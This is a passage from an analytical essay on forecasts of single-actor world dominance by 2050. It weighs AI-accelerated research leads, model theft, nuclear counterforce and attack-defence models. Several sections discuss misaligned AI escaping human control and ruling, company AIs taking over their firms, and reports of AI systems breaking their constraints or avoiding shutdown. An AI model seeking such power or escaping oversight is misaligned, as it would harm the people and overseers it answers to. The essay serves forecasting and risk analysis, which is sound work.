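We can also calculate the averages without listing all the orders. In a third of the orders, the deadline changes first and takes off 7.1 points. In a sixth, it changes after the opinion but before the condition and takes off 3.3. In the other half, it changes after the condition and has no effect. Its average effect is therefore a reduction of (1/3) × 7.1 + (1/6) × 3.3 + (1/2) × 0 = 2.9 points. Audoly and colleagues work through a similar case, in which one input has no effect unless another is present, and averaging divides their joint effect equally between the two.

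The Metaculus and Manifold forecasters disagree more than their unconverted estimates suggest, because the condition raises the Metaculus figure and brings it closer to Manifold's. If both forecasts assume that superintelligence exists, they differ by 38 points, compared with 31 before conversion. However, the Manifold price reflects the views of about 18 traders, so this is weak evidence of a wider disagreement.

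Using later dates changes the parts considerably. With a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2050, the deadline accounts for −14.6 points and the condition for +16.6. These two effects largely cancel, and opinion still accounts for −33.0.

Mei and Lin warn that the method works only if every combination of old and new inputs makes sense. For example, a bank may have approved an adjustment for only one economic scenario, so a forecast that combines it with another scenario would be meaningless. They recommend treating such inputs as a single factor. Our deadline and condition are closely linked, because "if superintelligence arrives" has to mean "if it arrives by some date". If we combine them into one factor called timing, timing accounts for +5.2 points and opinion for −36.2. This is close to the earlier result, but Mei and Lin point out that grouping can change the answer, so analysts should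 choose the groups before they see the results.

Each added factor doubles the number of combinations, so three factors require eight, and adding the event as a fourth would require sixteen. Nobody has published forecasts for most of these combinations, so each extra factor adds guesses, whereas for a bank the main burden is computing time.

### Which differences remain

Some differences disappear or shrink after conversion. The essay's view can be stated as 67%, 40% or 17%, depending on the question. In the broad count, the essay's 17% and Metaculus's 33% become 34% and 31% if we use the early dates for both. We can't tell which is really higher, because the essay's figure would be 29% if a quarter of catastrophes, rather than a third, left one AI system dominant.

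In the narrow count, the gap between Metaculus and the essay shrinks from 16 points to 9, with Metaculus at 25% and the essay at 16%. The 47-point gap between Manifold and the essay shrinks to 17–23 points in the broad count, but only to 33–39 points in the narrow count, because Manifold's traders seem to expect few catastrophes.

Conversion widens other differences. Suppose two people both accept the 33% for a singleton, but one uses Metaculus's dates for AGI and the other uses those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The first person's unconditional broad count is 31%, and the second's is 13%. The second person's count is also 21 points below the essay's, although the essay's published figure is 16 points below the 33% that person accepted.

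Estimates of dominance can differ because people disagree about something else, such as how long takeoff will last. We invented one chance of dominance after a fast takeoff and another after a slow one, and used the same two numbers for Lifland and Scott Alexander. Their totals then differed only because they expect takeoff to last for different lengths of time and measure different stages of it. None of the first three estimates in the comparison table comes with a probability of fast takeoff, so we can't calculate how much of their disagreement is about takeoff speed.

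The 6% for a company and the 33% for a singleton stay apart because they describe different events.

### Varying the chances of AGI and catastrophe

The comparison table uses different arrival dates for different sources. The next table instead gives all three sources the same chance that the AI they require arrives before 2050. It uses a 40% chance based on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, an 80% chance based on Metaculus forecasts for superintelligence, and a 95% chance based on Metaculus forecasts for AGI.

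| Estimate | 40% chance of arrival | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, narrow count | 7% | 13% | 16% |
| Metaculus, narrow count | 11% | 21% | 25% |
| Manifold, narrow count | 25% | 49% | 59% |
| Essay, broad count | 14% | 29% | 34% |
| Metaculus, broad count | 13% | 26% | 31% |
| Manifold, broad count | 26% | 51% | 61% |

Manifold's figure is the highest in every column, and the figures from the essay and Metaculus are within three points of each other in the broad count. All the figures are proportional to the chance of arrival, so the gaps between them are less than half as wide at a 40% chance as at 95%.

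The ranking can change if each group keeps its own dates. Manifold's broad count would match Metaculus's 31% if Manifold's traders gave superintelligence a 49% chance of arriving before 2050. At 40%, it would fall below the Metaculus figure, even though Manifold's price is almost twice as high.

The essay's estimates depend more on the chance of catastrophe than on the date. Suppose a reader agrees with the essay about how often the leading project will try to dominate, but thinks both kinds of attempt are safer by the same proportion. Each 10-point fall in the overall chance of catastrophe then adds 8.6 points to the essay's narrow count and 5.2 points to its broad count, before adjusting for the 2050 deadline. The narrow count rises faster because six sevenths of the essay's catastrophes come from bids for dominance.

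| Chance of catastrophe once superintelligence exists | Narrow count, 40% chance of arrival | Narrow count, 95% chance of arrival | Broad count, 40% chance of arrival | Broad count, 95% chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 59% | 26% | 61% |
| 18% (Metaculus) | 20% | 49% | 23% | 54% |
| 58% (the essay) | 7% | 16% | 14% | 34% |

The 5% is the median expert's estimate, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. It is probably too low for this purpose, because it covers only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity and leaves out futures in which people survive but lose their power. Even so, the essay's view of what the leading project will attempt is compatible with any narrow count from 7% to 59%.

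In this table, only the broad count depends on the share of catastrophes that leave one AI system dominant. With the essay's 58% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of arrival, raising that share by 10 percentage points adds 5.5 points to that count.

Metaculus's singleton forecast responds differently because we take its broad count of 31% as given. A higher chance of catastrophe only means that more of that 31% consists of AI takeovers. The narrow count is 30% if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, 25% if it is 18%, and 12% if it is 58%.

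Some combinations of inputs are more plausible than others. In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at only 1% if progress is slow. A reader who expects AGI late should therefore probably also expect a lower chance of catastrophe before 2050, which makes the bottom of the 40% columns less plausible than the top.

The essay and Metaculus agree in the broad count partly by coincidence. If the essay used Metaculus's 18% chance of catastrophe, its broad count would rise from 34% to 54%, 23 points above Metaculus's 31%. The essay's author thinks a bid for dominance is very likely, and also very likely to end in catastrophe, and together these beliefs produce almost the same broad count as the Metaculus forecast.

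## What forecasters still disagree about

Two forecasters can agree about when AGI will arrive, how long takeoff will last and how likely humanity is to survive, and still disagree about whether the leader will come to dominate. Converting their estimates to common assumptions can't remove this disagreement, because it is about P(U | C), the chance of dominance under the assumptions they share. Most of the argument is about how large a lead anyone can build and keep, and how useful it would be against a state with nuclear weapons.

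### Whether AI research widens a lead

People who expect one actor to dominate start from AI that does AI research. In *AI 2027*, research becomes 4 times as fast once AI surpasses human programmers, 25 times as fast once it surpasses human AI researchers, and 2,000 times as fast with superintelligence. If a rival is always one month behind, then by our calculation the leader does as much research in that month as people alone would do in four months at the first stage, about two years at the second and 167 years at the last. *AI 2027* concludes that the leading country will by default build up a decisive technological and military advantage. In its forecast, the race ends in war, a deal or "effective surrender".

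Sceptics reply that the rival's research speeds up too, just a month later. A short lead helps only if each round of self-improvement is much shorter than the lead. If training a new model takes three to six months, a leader that is one month ahead will still be partway through a round when its rival starts the same one. AI that keeps learning without retraining, or that improves the software around the model, would finish each round faster. New chip factories and power stations would still take months or years to build, though.

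Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead is enough to dominate, however fast AI progresses. If levels of AI capability were numbered, supporters of a race to AGI seem to assume that at some level, AI can defeat any rival one level behind. But it may take level 30 to defeat a rival at level 15. Both sides could then agree that very advanced AI would easily beat today's AI, and disagree only about whether anyone will ever be fifteen levels ahead.

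Diminishing returns would make such a gap harder to open. If each improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, the leader needs more of both to advance than the follower needs to catch up. The follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. But AI may find more efficient training methods that need no extra chips, and the resulting systems may find even better ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could produce a large lead, provided the gains do not soon shrink with each step.

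A lead in AI also has to become a lead in weapons, and forecasters disagree about how quickly that would happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, armies win mainly by having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast a leader could make them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, expects a further delay because, as he told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues for *AI and International Security* (2026), AI's military impact depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, superintelligence overcomes the limit on production by building robots very quickly. Someone who agrees with the scenario about research but doubts that robots could be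 built that fast should give a much lower chance of dominance.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, considers a closer race than the project's earlier *AI 2027*, because several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026. It puts the leading company about a month ahead of its American competitors and more than six months ahead of the best Chinese one. At 25 times the human pace, those leads are equal to about two years and more than twelve and a half years of human research. The chance that a country pulls ahead could therefore be much higher than the chance that a company does.

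### Theft, sabotage and war

A rival can also close the gap by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale. At the top level, a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 people generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3. Reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes, so a capable state could probably steal the model.

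*AI 2027* includes a theft of this kind, but the leader stays ahead. China steals the best American model in early 2027 but has less computing power to run and improve it. Its central data centre has about 10% of the world's computing power for AI, roughly as much as one top American company has. In one of the two endings, China's AI becomes superintelligent, but it is weaker than the American one and accepts a deal that gives it resources in deep space.

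Theft is a bigger obstacle if it happens repeatedly. A state with enough chips that steals the newest model every six months would never be much more than six months behind. The leader would therefore need good security throughout takeoff, including the months when its models are most valuable to a thief. AI may help companies defend themselves, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nobody knows yet whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

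A rival that cannot catch up might try to stop the leader by sabotaging or bombing its data centres. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to attack a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and an obvious intelligence explosion could alarm a government just as much. Secrecy therefore matters a great deal, because rivals can react only to progress they can see.

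Sabotage might also postpone dominance instead of preventing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect chips and training methods to keep improving until a dangerous project no longer needs a large data centre that others can target. A long enough delay would still lower the estimated probability of dominance by 2050.

In response to people who expect an intelligence explosion, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that very fast progress makes humans more likely to lose control of the leading AI, in which case no state or company has the advantage. This is a good reason to lower the narrow count, but not the broad count if the AI that escapes is a single system that goes on to rule.

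### Disarming a nuclear state

Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Pimpale thinks AI could make such a strike possible. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are much more doubtful. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, they explained that deterrence rests on "second-strike capability", a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. To defeat this capability, an attacker could try to destroy all the other side's weapons, cut the networks that carry the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles.

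Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works through seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and engineers design submarines to be quiet. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender can jam the sensors or play submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine has probably failed.

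An invented example shows how hard it is to destroy every submarine in a fleet. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. If the ten chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60% chance of destroying them all. To have a 99% chance overall, it needs a 99.9% chance against each. The chances may not be independent, because a new kind of sensor might expose every submarine at once. In that case the overall chance could be as high as 95%, but one unexpected countermeasure could also save the whole fleet.

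The attacker can't check these percentages beforehand. It can test a sensor or a missile, but not a full first strike, and it can't test malware on the actual command network it plans to disable. Lalwani asked Rodriguez to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even a president who believed this might not be certain enough to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads.

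Missile defence is a slower route. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, each dollar spent on offensive missiles now forces the other side to spend ten on defence. If AI automated most of interceptor design and production, interceptors might cost $100,000 each while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. We calculate that the cost of stopping a $1 million missile would have to fall to a hundredth of what it is now. Rivals would also notice a country building a huge missile shield and could respond before it was finished. Winter-Levy is more concerned about AI that gets more out of intelligence a state already collects, because other countries might not know that anything had changed.

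In a paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues illustrate how far a fast takeoff could upset military planning. Suppose that from 2030, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expected at the end of the submarine's service life.

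Winter-Levy agrees that a rival could be vulnerable if AI advances faster than the rival can adapt. But the attacker also needs time to test new systems, change its military doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps, and some of the defender's countermeasures are simple, such as covering roads with netting or building decoy launchers. A fast takeoff therefore makes disarmament more likely, but still not easy.

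Rendall and colleagues report a deeper dispute over whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon thinks even superintelligence would struggle against such countermeasures. Deudney and Singh compare superintelligence to a god, and on this view people guessing what it could do are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be very confident that deterrence will hold, but it doesn't justify confidence that deterrence will fail, because people who can't imagine what superintelligence could do can't know that it could disarm a nuclear power.

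Economic strength does not guarantee dominance either. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that an AI with resources worth more than half of world GDP could probably take over by direct military force. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on any issue over which Russia would risk nuclear war. The United States also had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars.

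These arguments are a stronger reason to doubt that a state will dominate than to doubt that an AI system will. A government fears retaliation because it has cities and citizens to lose. A misaligned AI with copies in many countries might not care about either, and it might gain control of governments without firing at them. Nuclear deterrence is therefore another reason to expect a wide gap between the narrow and broad counts.

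### States and companies

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks dominance is plausible for a major country but not for a company. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano writes that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily. He expects this to take less time as progress accelerates.

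Money is one reason to distinguish companies from governments. A company that keeps its best technology secret gives up the income from selling it, and in a fast-growing economy it could soon have less to spend on chips than competitors that do sell. A government can tax all of those companies to fund its own secret project. It also has an army and can seize any data centre on its territory.

Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the American government, rather than fighting the United States, through lobbying and activism made more effective by technology, and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually also imagines that the company's own AI systems have already taken over the company, which would add only to the broad count.

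A company that captures a government would still need that government to overcome other nuclear powers. If, to use invented numbers, the company has a 20% chance of capturing a major government, and that government then has a 25% chance of dominating the world, the company's chance by this route is 5%. Christiano and Kokotajlo could agree on the second probability and disagree only about the first.

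The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* shows how hard it can be to tell whether the dominant actor is a state or a company. A committee of company leaders and government officials controls a superintelligence that is loyal to them, which gives the committee power over humanity's future.

### A model of attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The Polarity Problem* turns the dispute about leads into one about three lengths of time. The lead is how long after the first AGI the second one comes into existence. The other two are the time the first AGI needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables the second, and the time the second needs to put up a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein predict a unipolar outcome when

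attack time < lead + defence time

The formula favours the leader, since a defender that works exactly as fast as the attacker still loses if it starts later.

Their example with a 92% chance of a unipolar outcome comes from giving a probability to each possible order of the three times.

| Order, longest first | Probability in the example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, attack, defence | 70% | Unipolar |
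| Lead, defence, attack | 20% | Unipolar |
| Defence, attack, lead | 1% | Unipolar |
| Defence, lead, attack | 1% | Unipolar |
| Attack, lead, defence | 4% | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lead | 4% | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 92%, which is a minimum. An attack that takes 10 days still succeeds if the lead is 7 days and defence takes 5, even though 10 days is longer than either.

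Their example with a chance of about 0.3% uses averages of 15 units of time for the lead, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defence. On average, the defence is ready 12 units before the attack. The standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1, which gives a combined standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The attack therefore succeeds only if the times differ from their averages by about 2.75 standard deviations in the leader's favour. We calculated what happens if only the average lead changes:

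| Average lead | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 25 | 32% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 35 | 97% |

Doubling the lead raises the chance of dominance from almost nothing to 75%, so two people who disagree moderately about the size of the lead can reach very different estimates. The chance rises this steeply partly because the standard deviations are small. If the lead and the attack time were three times as uncertain, the 0.3% in the first row would be 17%. Nobody knows these times to within a few units, so estimates close to 0% or 100% are hard to justify with this model.

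Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the leader decide whether to attack. If W is the value it places on winning, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking, it should attack when its chance of success is greater than

(N − F) ÷ (W − F)

In our own example, victory (W) is worth 1 and not attacking (N) is worth 0. If failure is as bad as victory is good (F = −1), the leader attacks when its chance of success is above 50%. If failure is 99 times as bad (F = −99), the leader needs a chance above 99%. Nuclear retaliation could easily be that bad for a government, in which case a first strike with a 95% chance of success would not be worth trying. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AGIs to attack almost whenever they can unless the penalty for failure is substantial.

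More rivals also make dominance less likely, because the leader has to divide its resources and beat every one of them. If it has a 90% chance against each of four rivals and the contests are independent, its chance of beating all four is 66%. An AGI that isn't sure it is the leader has a further reason to defend itself first, because another AGI may already be preparing an attack.

The model's 92% estimate assumes that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. To get an unconditional estimate, a forecaster has to multiply the 92% by the chance that such an AGI exists before 2050, then add the chance that people dominate using obedient AI. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. We calculate that the average probability across all the researchers surveyed could have been anywhere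 from 20% to 70%, which would reduce the 92% to between 18% and 64% before adding the chance that people dominate.

### Which near-term questions divided forecasters in 2022 and 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies to find out which near-term events would change people's minds about AI. Both were about the risk of catastrophe, not dominance, and took place when AI was far less capable than it is now, but they are still useful as tests of the method.

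For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. It asked each which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimate of the AI risk if it did or didn't happen.

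The study measured how much each forecaster expected to learn from a question. A question about a dramatic event scores poorly if the event is very unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance. If an event has a 1% chance and would raise that estimate to 60%, learning whether it happens changes the estimate by only about one percentage point on average. If an event has a 50% chance and would move the estimate to 15% or 5%, depending on whether it happens, the change is five points. The researchers expressed the scores as percentages of the most a forecaster could learn.

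| Question | Where it came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, votes or freedom of movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | Interviews | 1.59% |
| "Superalignment" succeeds | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
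| AI passes a Turing test that two technologists bet on | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But even the best question in the table provided only about a sixteenth of the information available. In August 2024, Metaculus opened *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series based on the study, with four of the most informative questions and a pair of conditional forecasts for each.

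The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. Will Aldred, the Metaculus question writer, found it odd that the experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if there was a "warning shot" as if there wasn't, since a warning might frighten governments into making AI safer. A warning could have that effect and still be a sign of greater risk, because warnings are more common in futures where AI is dangerous.

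#### Two groups who argued for eight weeks

The second study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

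One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer, due by 2030, should close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and about many of its capabilities, did little to separate the groups. Sceptics generally gave theoretical arguments little weight but said that real demonstrations would change their minds. Rendall and colleagues can now point to AI systems that knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them, evidence that the sceptics of 2023 could not have taken into account.

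The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become, although people often assume this divides them. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They disagreed by about four centuries about how long AI would take to gain power once it had the ability. Forecasters of dominance who agree on a date for AGI could easily disagree in the same way.

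The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common this pattern is. It does suggest that another question about benchmark scores or economic growth would do little to reduce disagreement among forecasters about dominance.

### Questions about leads, catching up and theft

Better questions would ask about the steps between having the best AI and dominating. The two sides should expect different answers to each of these:

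| Question | Expected by people who think a leader will dominate | Expected by sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of 2028, how many months earlier had the leading developer's best internal model reached the level of its closest rival's? | Six or more | Three or fewer |
| By the end of 2030, will the leader's lead in months have shrunk by a smaller factor than AI research has sped up? | Yes | No |
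| Before 2030, will a government confirm that another state has stolen one of the world's three most capable models? | No | Yes |
| A year after such a theft, will the thief's best model be as capable as the victim's? | No | Yes |

We chose the dates and thresholds, and forecasters might improve on them. Each question about leads needs two versions, one comparing the top two companies and one comparing the best American and Chinese models, since a country may be far ahead while its top companies are level with each other. An independent evaluator would have to test the companies' internal models confidentially, because the best of these may be months ahead of anything the public can use.

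The second question tests Kokotajlo's correction that a lead measured in time shrinks as everyone's progress speeds up. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and research then becomes four times as fast. If the lead falls to two months, it represents as much research as before. If it stays at eight months, it represents four times as much, and people who expect a lead to compound are right. If it falls below two months, rivals are catching up.

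Theft is harder to measure because a victim may not notice it or may keep it secret, so a "no" would be weak evidence that models are safe. The follow-up question matters more, since the leader in *AI 2027* stays ahead after a theft because it has more computing power.

To connect the answers to dominance, forecasters should also estimate the chance of a unipolar outcome before 2050 under each possible answer. Suppose one forecaster currently puts that chance at 50% and another at 10%. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that the lead will be at least six months. She would raise her estimate to 55% if it is and lower it to 30% if it isn't. The second thinks there is a 20% chance of such a lead, and would raise his estimate to 30% or lower it to 5%. Either answer would narrow the gap between them from 40 points to 25. This invented question closes more than a third of the gap, but one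 of the best questions in the 2023 collaboration was expected to close only 5%, so a real question would probably close less.

The dispute about nuclear weapons is much harder to turn into a question of this kind. A state that learned to track every enemy submarine would keep quiet about it, and even it couldn't be sure that a strike would work. Outsiders might see other nuclear powers building more decoys or putting their missiles on higher alert, but that would show only that those powers were worried.
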